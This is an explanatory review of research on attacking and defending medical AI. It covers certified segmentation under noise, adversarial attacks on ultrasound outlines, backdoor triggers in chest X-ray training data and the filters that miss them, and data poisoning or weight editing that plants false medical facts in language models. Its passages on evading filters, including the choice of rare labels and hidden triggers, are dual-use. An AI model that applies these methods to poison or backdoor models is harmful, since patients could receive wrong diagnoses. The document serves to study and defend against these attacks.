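*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to medicine. It was the only study of outlines that Fillioux and colleagues (2026) named when describing earlier work on certified medical models.

SegCertify needs a segmentation model trained on noisy images. Laousy and colleagues wanted to use ordinary models, so they remove the noise first with a diffusion model, an image generator like Stable Diffusion. Such a model works through numbered time steps, and at each step t it expects an image that contains a particular mixture of picture and noise. The method works as follows:

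1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Find the time step whose noise level matches. At step t, the diffusion model expects the picture multiplied by √a and noise of variance 1 − a, where a shrinks as t grows. The right step is the one at which (1 − a)/a = σ². For σ = 0.25 this gives a = 0.94, and for σ = 1 it gives a = 0.5.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √a and let the diffusion model predict the clean image in a single step.
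4. Outline the cleaned image with the ordinary segmentation model.
5. Do this for 10 noisy copies to guess each pixel's label, then for 100 fresh copies to count the votes.
6. Label each pixel whose agreement is shown to exceed 75% after the Holm correction, at 99.9% confidence for the whole image. Abstain on the others.

Denoising in one step is faster than denoising through all the time steps, and it gave better outlines. Repeated denoising relies more on the model's ability to generate a plausible picture, and can add features that were never in the scan. The diffusion model was trained on everyday photographs, yet it outperformed denoisers that the team had trained specifically on chest X-rays.

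### Results on five datasets

The team used three sets of chest X-rays. The JSRT dataset has 247 images with outlines of lungs, hearts and collarbones, and the other two sets have 138 and 662 images with outlines of lungs only. The team also used 2,694 photographs of skin lesions and 612 colonoscopy images with outlines of polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. They kept a fifth of each set for testing. The table gives certified Dice scores for ResUNet++, the most robust of their three networks. The chest results are from JSRT.

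| Method | σ | Radius | Lungs | Hearts | Collarbones | Skin lesions | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| SegCertify | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| SegCertify | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With diffusion model | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| With diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
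| With diffusion model | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Without noise or any defence, the same network scored 0.97 for lungs, 0.94 for hearts and 0.93 for collarbones. The new method loses little on lungs and hearts, even with strong noise, but on collarbones it loses 0.15 at the weakest noise level and most of the outline at the strongest.

The comparison with SegCertify is less one-sided than the bottom rows suggest, because Laousy and colleagues trained SegCertify's network with noise of 0.25 but also tested it at 0.50 and 1.00. Fischer and colleagues, who developed SegCertify, had already found that it works best at the noise level used in training, so networks trained at 0.50 and 1.00 would probably have done better. At 0.25, where the test is fair, SegCertify scores slightly higher on JSRT and lower on the other two kinds of image. The diffusion model's more certain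 advantage is that a hospital can keep its ordinary network, whereas the network trained on noise scored only 0.91 for lungs on clean X-rays.

High scores for large organs also depend on the network. DeeplabV2, another of the three networks, fell from 0.80 to 0.04 on lungs in the set of 662 X-rays, but it still scored 0.85 at the strongest noise in the set of 138.

The guarantees cover very small changes. The largest radius in the table, spread evenly over a 512 by 512 X-ray, allows each pixel to change by 0.0013, about a third of one grey level.

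### Why collarbones suffer most

Strong noise hides fine detail, and the denoiser cannot restore it. The denoised images have softer edges, whose positions then vary from copy to copy.

A misplaced edge lowers the Dice score of a thin structure much more than that of a thick one. If a model draws every outline three pixels too far in, a lung of 150 by 300 pixels shrinks to 144 by 294 and has a Dice score of 0.97. A collarbone of 15 by 150 pixels shrinks to 9 by 144 and scores 0.73. A nodule of 12 by 12 pixels shrinks to 6 by 6 and scores 0.40.

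*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order of loss on photographs of faces. As noise increased, ordinary smoothing lost the eyes, brows and lips first, then the larger parts of the face.

Polyps are the five datasets' only lesions inside an organ, and their score fell from 0.65 to 0.26 even with the diffusion model. The chest X-ray sets have outlines of lungs, hearts and collarbones but not of lung nodules. The collarbone results suggest that small nodules would score lower than collarbones, since a nodule is short as well as narrow. A hospital could therefore have a sound guarantee for the outline of a lung but almost none for a clinically important nodule inside it.

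The abstention rate is not a reliable sign of this failure. At the strongest noise, SegCertify scored 0.00 on skin lesions while abstaining on only 1% of pixels. Most likely, the network labelled nearly everything as healthy skin in nearly every noisy copy, so the vote was almost unanimous. Niazi and colleagues found a similar collapse on faces, where abstention fell from 40% to 9% of pixels as σ rose from 0.5 to 1.0, even though hardly any of the outlines were still right.

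### The pixels that the score leaves out

Laousy and colleagues exclude the pixels on which the system abstained when they compute the certified Dice score. This can make an outline look much better than it is.

Suppose a collarbone covers 1,000 pixels. The system labels 500 of them correctly, calls 50 background, and abstains on the other 450. It also marks 50 background pixels as collarbone. If the abstained pixels don't count, the true collarbone has 550 pixels, the predicted one has 550, and they share 500, so the Dice score is (2 × 500)/(550 + 550) = 0.91. If the abstained pixels count as missed, the true collarbone has 1,000 pixels and the score is (2 × 500)/(1,000 + 550) = 0.65. In both cases, a doctor would see an outline missing half the bone.

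A gap of 450 pixels would barely change the abstention rate for the whole image, because it is only 0.17% of a 512 by 512 X-ray. For JSRT, Laousy and colleagues give only this overall rate, not one for each organ. With the diffusion model, the overall rate rises from 5% to 12% as σ goes from 0.25 to 1.00. Twelve percent is about 31,000 pixels, seven times the area of two collarbones measuring 15 by 150 pixels each, and the team's pictures show the blank areas growing around the collarbones. The true loss for collarbones may be worse than the fall from 0.78 to 0.28.

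Leaving out the hard pixels may also help explain why SegCertify's certified score for lungs at σ = 0.25 is 0.96, while the same network scores only 0.91 on clean X-rays without voting. The other likely cause is that the network was trained on noisy images and performs better on them.

### Alternatives to leaving pixels blank

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives an unstable pixel a broader label instead of none. In a street scene, a pixel whose predicted label switches between "car" and "truck" is labelled "vehicle". This would help a medical model with many related labels, such as the separate lobes of a lung, but not one that only distinguishes lesions from healthy skin, because the only label covering both would apply to every pixel.

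In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case one. They run the model on thousands of randomly altered copies of an image and calculate how far its score for each pixel is likely to move. On lung X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, they are 99.7% confident that their verdict on which pixels are stable holds for at least 99.9% of random changes of the kind they sampled. A run took 5.6 minutes on average.

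This is useful against accidental noise, but an attacker looks for the remaining 0.1%. In the made-up risk score from the beginning, random changes had about a hundredth of the effect of deliberately chosen ones, so random sampling would almost never have found a change that altered the diagnosis.

### Three quick defences for thyroid ultrasound

Certified smoothing runs the model a hundred or more times per image. Defences that need less computation clean or vary the image a few times, but they come with no guarantee. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, tested three such defences on a network that outlines thyroid nodules. They trained the network on ultrasound clips of 140 nodules and attacked one image each from clips of 31 other nodules.

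Two attacks are designed around the way ultrasound images look. The speckle attack strengthens the natural graininess of the image near the edge of the nodule. The frequency attack splits the image into waves of different widths and shifts the medium-sized ones, which carry much of the tissue's texture. In both black-box attacks, the attacker sees only the predicted outline and may try 500 altered images per clip. The average Dice score fell from 0.76 to 0.47 under the speckle attack and to 0.65 under the frequency attack.

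| Defence | Untouched | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Average over five randomly resized and blurred copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blur, then a median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote over five shifted, resized, blurred and noisy copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The fixed blur with a median filter did best against the speckle attack, but it recovered only 36% of the loss. The other two methods recovered 28% to 29%. All three gains were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0017). None of the gains against the frequency attack was statistically significant.

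The fixed filter enlarged the outlines on untouched images. The network found 81% of the nodule, up from 76%, but only 76% of the area it marked was nodule, down from 81%. These changes cancel out in the Dice score, which hardly moved, so Dietrich and McShannon describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. The larger outlines still matter if a doctor uses them to measure a nodule.

The attacks did not adapt to the defences, because the team made the altered images once, against the undefended network, and then passed the same images through each defence. They call this realistic, since a hospital may add a defence without telling anyone, but also list it as a limitation. But the attacker they assume, who can only submit images and look at the outlines, would be querying the system as the hospital runs it, with the filter already in place. Over 500 attempts, the attacker would then tend to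 find changes that survive the filter, even without knowing it was there. The scores of 0.55 to 0.57 are therefore probably too high.

Certified smoothing would not have covered these attacks either. The speckle changes had an average L2 size of 5.9 and the frequency changes averaged 5.0, but the largest certified radius for the chest X-rays was 0.67. With the same 75% threshold, certifying a radius of 5.9 would need noise with a standard deviation of 8.7, almost nine times the full range from black to white.

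## Finding a backdoor in pneumonia X-ray training data

Smoothing does not remove a backdoor, so the developer has to find the poisoned training images and retrain without them. Looking for unusual values, as filters for patient records do, rarely works on image pixels, because a small trigger changes an X-ray far less than ordinary X-rays differ from one another. Two methods from 2018 look instead for the trigger's effect inside the trained network. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) tested both methods, separately and combined, on a small public set of chest X-rays.

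### Two filters that look inside the network

Each layer of a neural network represents an image as a list of numbers, called activations. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pneumonia X-rays and labels them "normal". A network trained on them learns to respond to the trigger, so these X-rays should produce different activations from truly normal ones, even though the network classifies both as normal.

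Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this difference one class at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations a of every image labelled "normal".
2. Compute the class average, ā, and find the direction v in which the activations vary most.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, s = ((a − ā) · v)².
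4. Delete the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes, and retrain.

In a made-up example, 90 normal X-rays sit at 0 along the main direction and 10 poisoned ones sit at 10. The average is 1, and each X-ray's score is its squared distance from that average, so the normal X-rays score 1 and the poisoned ones score 81.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten equal classes. With 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered photographs. After the deletion, the retrained network misclassified triggered photographs at most about one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data. The same scoring, applied directly to the pixels, did not detect the poisoned images.

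The proof that the method works assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned and that the poisoned and clean images are far enough apart. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction, the group averages must be at least σ√(6/ε) apart. That distance is 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is. For the hypothetical insider who adds 250 images to a million, it would be about 120σ if 600,000 of the images were labeled "no cancer". The method can work at smaller distances than the proof requires, but a few poisoned images in a very large class are hard to find.

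*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that splits the images of each class into two groups by similarity of their activations. A clean class tends to split roughly in half. In a poisoned class, Chen and colleagues found that more than 99% of the poisoned images landed in a different group from the genuine ones, so a clearly smaller group is suspect. Tamang's version flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without a limit, the filter would flag images in every clean class, because the algorithm always returns two groups.

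Tamang combines the filters in a fused score:

g = ½ × (rank of the spectral score within the class, from 0 to 1) + ½ × (1 if clustering flags the image, otherwise 0).

An X-ray that ranks above 90% of its class scores 0.95 if clustering flags it and 0.45 if not. No unflagged image can score above a flagged one, so the spectral part only sorts images within the flagged and unflagged groups.

### Results on the X-rays

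The training set had 4,708 X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, 1,214 normal and the rest showing pneumonia. Tamang put a 3-by-3-pixel white square near the bottom right corner of some pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them as normal. The poisoned images made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set, and Tamang used a clean set as a control. Tamang ran each version five times from different random starting points, and did the same with CIFAR-10.

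The table gives the averages, with AUROCs for telling poisoned images from clean ones.

| Images | Poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Spectral AUROC | Poison flagged by clustering | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
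| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 76.8% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 76.2% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 76.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

About 47 poisoned X-rays were enough to create a backdoor that nearly always worked, and accuracy on clean images did not reveal it. Clean accuracy fell to an average of 75.6% at the highest poisoning rate, largely because one of the five runs reached only 46.8%, for reasons Tamang could not establish. The other four averaged 82.8%.

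The spectral AUROC on X-rays falls as the amount of poison grows, but the filter itself did hardly any worse. Tamang ranks each image within its own class and then compares ranks across classes, so the most unusual X-ray labelled "pneumonia", though unaltered, ranks as high as the most unusual one labelled "normal". Even if every poisoned X-ray ranked above every truly normal one, this rule would give AUROCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates, and the measured values are within 0.006 of these. The spectral filter separated the poisoned X-rays from the normal ones almost perfectly, but the clustering flag was needed to identify which class was poisoned.

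The fused score has no clear advantage over clustering alone, though. At the 10% poisoning rate, clustering flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in each run and no clean ones. Those yes-or-no flags have an AUROC of about 0.998, compared with 0.996 for the fused score. Tamang claims only that the fused score beats the spectral filter.

Tamang's software also reports which images both filters flag, counting the top tenth of each class as flagged by the spectral filter. In one run with 5% poisoning, clustering found all 235 poisoned X-rays, but both filters flagged only 145 of them. After poisoning, the class labelled "normal" had 1,449 images, so the spectral filter could flag at most 145 in that class. If more than a tenth of a class is poisoned, requiring both filters to agree will always miss some of the poisoned images.

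These X-rays are a much easier test than hospital X-rays would be. At 28 pixels across, an X-ray shows the rough shape of the lungs but not small nodules. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, a square covering the same share of the image would be about 110 pixels wide, and anyone who opened the file would see it. Tamang did not test a fainter trigger or an attacker who knew about the filters.

### When half of a class is poisoned

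On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, both filters failed while the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. What matters to the filters is the poisoned share of the class that receives the false labels. If that class originally makes up a share q of the data, and the attacker relabels a further share p, the poisoned share of the class is

p / (q + p).

For the X-rays at the highest rate, the poisoned share is 10/(25.8 + 10), or 28%, which is below the 35% limit. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the data, so the poisoned share is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. Even if clustering separated the poisoned photographs from the genuine ones, neither group would have been small enough to flag. Tamang confirmed that the filter flagged none of the 50,000 photographs in any of the five runs, but did not check how the filter had divided the class.

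Tamang does not explain why the spectral filter, which does not use the 35% limit, failed, but the way the filter computes its score suggests a reason. If the made-up example had 50 clean X-rays at 0 and 50 poisoned ones at 10, the average would be 5 and every X-ray would score 25, so the ranking could not separate poisoned X-rays from clean ones. Tran and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that less than half of the class is poisoned.

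The filters can also raise false alarms on clean data. In two of the five control runs on CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean photographs, and it flagged none in the other three. Each class has 5,000 photographs, so 1,731 would be 34.6% of one class, just under the limit. The filter may have flagged a natural subgroup of one class, such as one breed of dog, instead of scattered images. In a hospital, such a subgroup could be all the X-rays from portable machines, and deleting them would produce a model that performs badly on X-rays of that kind. There were no false alarms on the clean X-rays.

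### Rare diseases

The 35% limit causes more trouble with rare diseases, because a small amount of poison makes up a large share of the class. If a class contains p poisoned images and q genuine ones, and clustering separates them perfectly, the filter flags the poisoned group only when p is less than 0.54q. When p exceeds 1.86q, the genuine images make up less than 35% of the class, and the filter flags them instead. Between these values, it flags neither group.

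| Genuine share of the data | Filter flags the poison | Filter flags nothing | Filter flags the genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8% (Tamang's normal X-rays) | Up to 13.9% poisoning | 13.9% to 47.9% | Above 47.9% |
| 10% (a CIFAR-10 class) | Up to 5.4% | 5.4% to 18.6% | Above 18.6% |
| 2% | Up to 1.08% | 1.08% to 3.7% | Above 3.7% |
| 0.5% | Up to 0.27% | 0.27% to 0.93% | Above 0.93% |

If 2,000 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays show a certain disease, an attacker who falsely gives 1,100 others that label escapes the filter. If only 500 show the disease and the attacker mislabels 1,000 others, the genuine cases make up a third of the class, and the filter would flag all 500 of them for deletion and keep the poisoned ones. The spectral filter would make the same mistake, because the genuine cases would be twice as far from the class average as the poisoned ones and score four times as high.

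An attacker who wants to bill for an expensive treatment might choose a rare label. Someone who wants to hide a disease would use the label "normal", which is usually the largest class, so the 35% limit would seldom matter.

Chen and colleagues suggest testing a suspect group by retraining without it and checking whether the new model's predictions match the group's labels. For the disease with 500 genuine cases, this test would wrongly suggest that the genuine cases are mislabelled. Without those cases, the only remaining examples of the disease are poisoned, so the new model learns to recognise the trigger and gives the genuine patients some other diagnosis. Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a person the average image of each group, which would work here because a white square in a fixed place would stand out in one of the two averages.

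Counting labels would also help. If a disease normally appears in 0.5% of a hospital's X-rays but suddenly accounts for 1.5% of the training labels, someone should investigate the increase. Counting won't detect an attack that alters images already carrying the chosen label without changing any labels.

### Triggers that nobody can see

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor attack designed specifically for medical images. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The attack mixes some of the strength of another picture's broadest waves into the scan's and leaves the positions unchanged, so organs and lesions keep their shapes and places while the overall shading changes slightly.

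On photographs of skin lesions, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time when a tenth of the training images were poisoned, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 86.2% to 85.4%. On CT scans of kidneys, it made the model label 71% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney. It was much weaker on endoscopy images, where it misled the model on 17% of the marked objects.

The trigger survived several defences that work on the trained model. One removes the neurons that respond least to clean images. Removing 40% of them cut the success rate of a white-square backdoor to below 10%, but Feng and colleagues' backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time with 80% removed. Another defence, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct a small trigger and reports a backdoor if its score exceeds 2. The score was 2.56 for the white square and 1.26 for the hidden trigger.

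Feng and colleagues did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering, and Tamang did not test their attack. The filters might still work, because the network has to learn a distinct response to this trigger, as it does to a white square. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) casts doubt on this by describing poisoned images that do not visibly contain the trigger and whose activations closely resemble those of clean images. The researchers ran spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. They even specified which class to check, but the filter found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half in the best case.

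Drawing on the wider literature, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that filters of this kind work against a patch that the attacker reuses on every image, but are less effective when the trigger varies between images.

In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) describe a newer filter that relies even more on the trigger being a fixed patch. They train a very simple network that should learn little except the trigger, then take the 20 images in each class that it classifies most confidently. They look for pixels that strongly affect the network's answer and hardly vary among those images. If pasting these pixels into other images changes the answer, the filter treats them as the trigger and removes every image that contains them. The developer can then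 see what the attacker inserted. However, X-rays often have letters marking left and right in similar places, so a hospital would have to check that the filter had not mistaken one for a trigger. A change in shading across the whole scan would not fit the method's assumption of a small pattern.

### Cleaning from a few verified images

Against clean-label attacks, which alter only the images, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a small set of images that an expert has already checked. Their standard set has 22 images from the training data: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two known to be poisoned. A network trained on a separate collection of photographs measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The estimated chance that image i is poisoned is

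Σ exp(τ × similarity of i and j), summed over the poisoned examples j, divided by the same sum over all 22 examples.

The software deletes the image if its score is at least 0.5. The scale τ, which was about 13 in one test, determines how much the closest examples count. At that value, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all the clean ones scores 0.95. If its similarity to the clean ones is 0.7 instead, the score drops to 0.57.

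Han and colleagues compared this with activation clustering and with SPECTRE, a stronger version of spectral signatures, on CIFAR-10. The attackers altered 10% of the images in one class, which is 1% of the data, and left the labels correct. The table gives attack success rates after cleaning and retraining. In the last three attacks, the attacker selected the images that were most useful to poison.

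| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Patch | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Blended picture | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wave pattern | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering had almost no effect on three of the four attacks, one of which used a patch. SAGE weakened all four and kept clean accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%, but the backdoors still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images. Another filter, FLARE, reduced every attack's success rate to about 10% or less, but the resulting models were right only 46% to 55% of the time.

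SAGE did better against attacks that use no trigger and aim to change the model's answer for one particular image. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total, so roughly a third to a half of the deleted images were clean.

The main practical difficulty is getting the two poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. A hospital would probably have confirmed examples only after an investigation had uncovered an attack, so the method seems better suited to cleaning the data afterwards than to detecting the attack.

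The verified clean images also have to cover every class, so a hospital would need confirmed cases of each rare disease. When Han and colleagues picked the images at random, the method deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They did not test the method on medical images, and they warn that it may work less well on them because the network that measures similarity was trained on everyday photographs.

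### Checking labels with an independent network

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the labels on training images without altering the images themselves. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, October 2026) used an existing attack of this kind, called FLIP, which changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. No training image contained the trigger, but the trained model gave the attacker's answer on 99.7% of truck images that did.

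Dey and Islam asked whether filters fail against this attack because of the test they apply or because of the network whose activations they read. They kept the test the same and changed the network. The test measures how often an image's label disagrees with those of its 20 nearest neighbours. For an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats, its AUROC was

- 0.546 with the network trained on the poisoned labels,
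- 0.967 with DINOv2, a public network that learned from images without labels, and
- 0.995 with a network trained on the correct labels, which a hospital would not have.

A network trained on false labels adjusts its activations to fit them, so the activations no longer show which labels are false. Dey and Islam's best test compares each image's DINOv2 activations with the average for each class and flags images that match another class better than the one they are labeled as. The table gives the number of clean images, out of 50,000, that each method deletes to catch 90% of the 1,500 false labels.

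| Method | Network it reads | Trucks mistaken for deer | Dogs mistaken for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Trained on the poisoned labels | 11,145 | Never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | Trained on the poisoned labels | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | Trained on the poisoned labels | 8,555 | Never reaches 90% |
| Class averages | DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

Retraining on the cleaned data cut the success rate of the attack on dogs from 94.7% to 24.3%, and that of the attack on trucks to 0.2%. Dogs and cats look alike, so a false label stands out less. Many diagnoses resemble each other at least as closely, such as pneumonia and fluid in the lungs from heart failure.

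The same approach might catch the white-square attack and Feng and colleagues' hidden trigger, because both give images false labels. A pneumonia X-ray labelled "normal" is mislabelled whatever trigger it carries. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would require a network that can tell pneumonia X-rays from normal ones, and Dey and Islam name their reliance on the network as their main limitation. DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10, and its activations may not group medical scans by diagnosis. A network trained on chest X-rays from elsewhere might do better, provided nobody has poisoned it.

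Simply moving the older filters to DINOv2 does not work. For dogs mistaken for cats, the AUROC of activation clustering within the poisoned class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. Clustering does not use the labels and relies on the network having learned the backdoor, but DINOv2 has not learned it.

A filter with a high AUROC can still fail to stop an attack. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average test on the dog images (0.959 against 0.951). But when both deleted the same number of images, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average test. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while the filter deletes only the most suspicious few per cent of images. The class-average test was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker chose which labels to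 change with that test in mind, the test found 1.4% of the changed labels, while the cruder comparison with neighbours found 58.5%.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Around 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss how it affects a model without a backdoor. Most of the attacks used visible triggers and false labels.

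Tamang's study includes a clean control and repeated runs, as the review recommends, but like other studies, it relies on small images and one visible trigger.

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences themselves, using more than 170 days of computing time. Spectral signatures did badly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size. The table's figures are averages over several attacks and networks.

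| Poisoned share of the data | Attack success rate after filtering | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

The calculation for rare diseases helps explain this. Each class makes up 1% of the data, so an attacker who relabels another 1% as the target class poisons half of that class, and one who relabels 5% poisons 83% of it. At those rates, the spectral score can no longer distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, since backdoors generally work better with more poisoned images.

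The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well several could do. Results on one dataset did not reliably predict results on another. Meta-Sift, which tries to select a clean subset of the data, left models with only 9% to 13% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it was the only effective defence, with attack success rates of about 1% or less and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%.

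## Screening medical language models for planted falsehoods

A filter for poisoned X-rays can compare each image with others that have the same label, but language models learn mostly from text without labels. During pretraining, a model processes billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many from the web, and learns to predict each one from those before it. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. A false medical article in the pretraining text can make the model's answers less accurate without any trigger or false label for a filter to find.

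### Breast cancer notes and the wrong painkiller

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe their study as the first of its kind on a clinical model that writes text. They attacked BioGPT, an open biomedical model, and a version they had adapted to breast cancer with 65,000 de-identified notes from the Mayo Clinic. In one attack, they fine-tuned the models on fluent answers that contained a planted term, such as mesna instead of Tylenol for pain. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. In the other, they edited the models' parameters directly to replace the link between pain and Tylenol.

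The fine-tuned models used the planted terms much more often, but their automatic scores for fluency and similarity to a correct answer stayed close to those of the clean models. A hospital therefore can't rely on such scores to detect poisoning. Editing a model directly produced clumsier text.

Cleaning the training data does not protect a model against someone editing its weights directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant false biomedical facts, while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A hospital that downloads a model also needs to check that nobody has altered the file since the developer released it.

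### Two thousand false articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied poisoning during pretraining. They used the Pile, a public training collection of 22 datasets, and classed seven of them as vulnerable because nobody rigorously vets what users upload. One of the seven, a huge collection of web pages called Common Crawl, contains a significant share of the Pile's mentions of medical concepts, although most are in research papers and abstracts from PubMed.

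The team used a chat model to write false articles about general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, at less than $100 for 50,000 articles. They simulated the attack by replacing a set share of the training text with false articles, rather than posting them online. They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters. In the poisoned models' training data, 0.5% or 1% of the tokens were false. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with much smaller shares of false text.

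The smallest share of poisoned training data that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, or about one million tokens, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. At the team's prices, those articles would cost less than $4.

To measure harm, the team gave each model a short opening to continue, such as the name of a drug followed by "risks" or "treatment". Clinicians then judged whether the passages could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written them.

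The researchers trained their own poisoned models, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where they work, suggests in its account that they poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Their models were far smaller than those a hospital would buy today, so the 0.001% figure may not apply to current products.

### Why medical exams did not reveal the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot. The benchmarks use multiple-choice or yes-no-maybe questions, many from medical exams, and few are likely to concern the poisoned topics. The English test in MedQA, one of the benchmarks, has 1,273 questions. If ten of them concerned a poisoned drug and the model went from right to wrong on all ten, its score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that scores 30%. Models this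 small also tend to score not far above guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such questions mainly test recall. They recommend testing with realistic cases that take several steps to solve, which they expect to reveal a poisoned model's faulty reasoning.

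An experiment outside medicine gives this some support. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capital cities. They then ran games in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. With 500 false statements per country, the pick changed from the true capital to the planted one in 63 of the smallest model's games. In 26 of these, the model still favoured the true capital when asked directly. A model can therefore answer a direct question about a fact correctly and still give other answers that lead to a wrong decision.

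### Checking answers against a graph

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks what a model writes, so it needs no access to the training data. It compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each one as an origin, a relationship and a target, such as "aspirin / treats / headache".
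2. A second model, trained on PubMed searches, finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph. This allows "lung cancer" to match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software checks whether the graph contains the resulting relation.
4. If the claim is negative, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the software reverses the result.
5. If any claim fails the check, the software flags the answer.

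The graph, BIOS, has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, which its developers extracted automatically from PubMed. The main version of the defence sends text to GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, although NYU Langone describes the defence as easy to run on consumer hardware.

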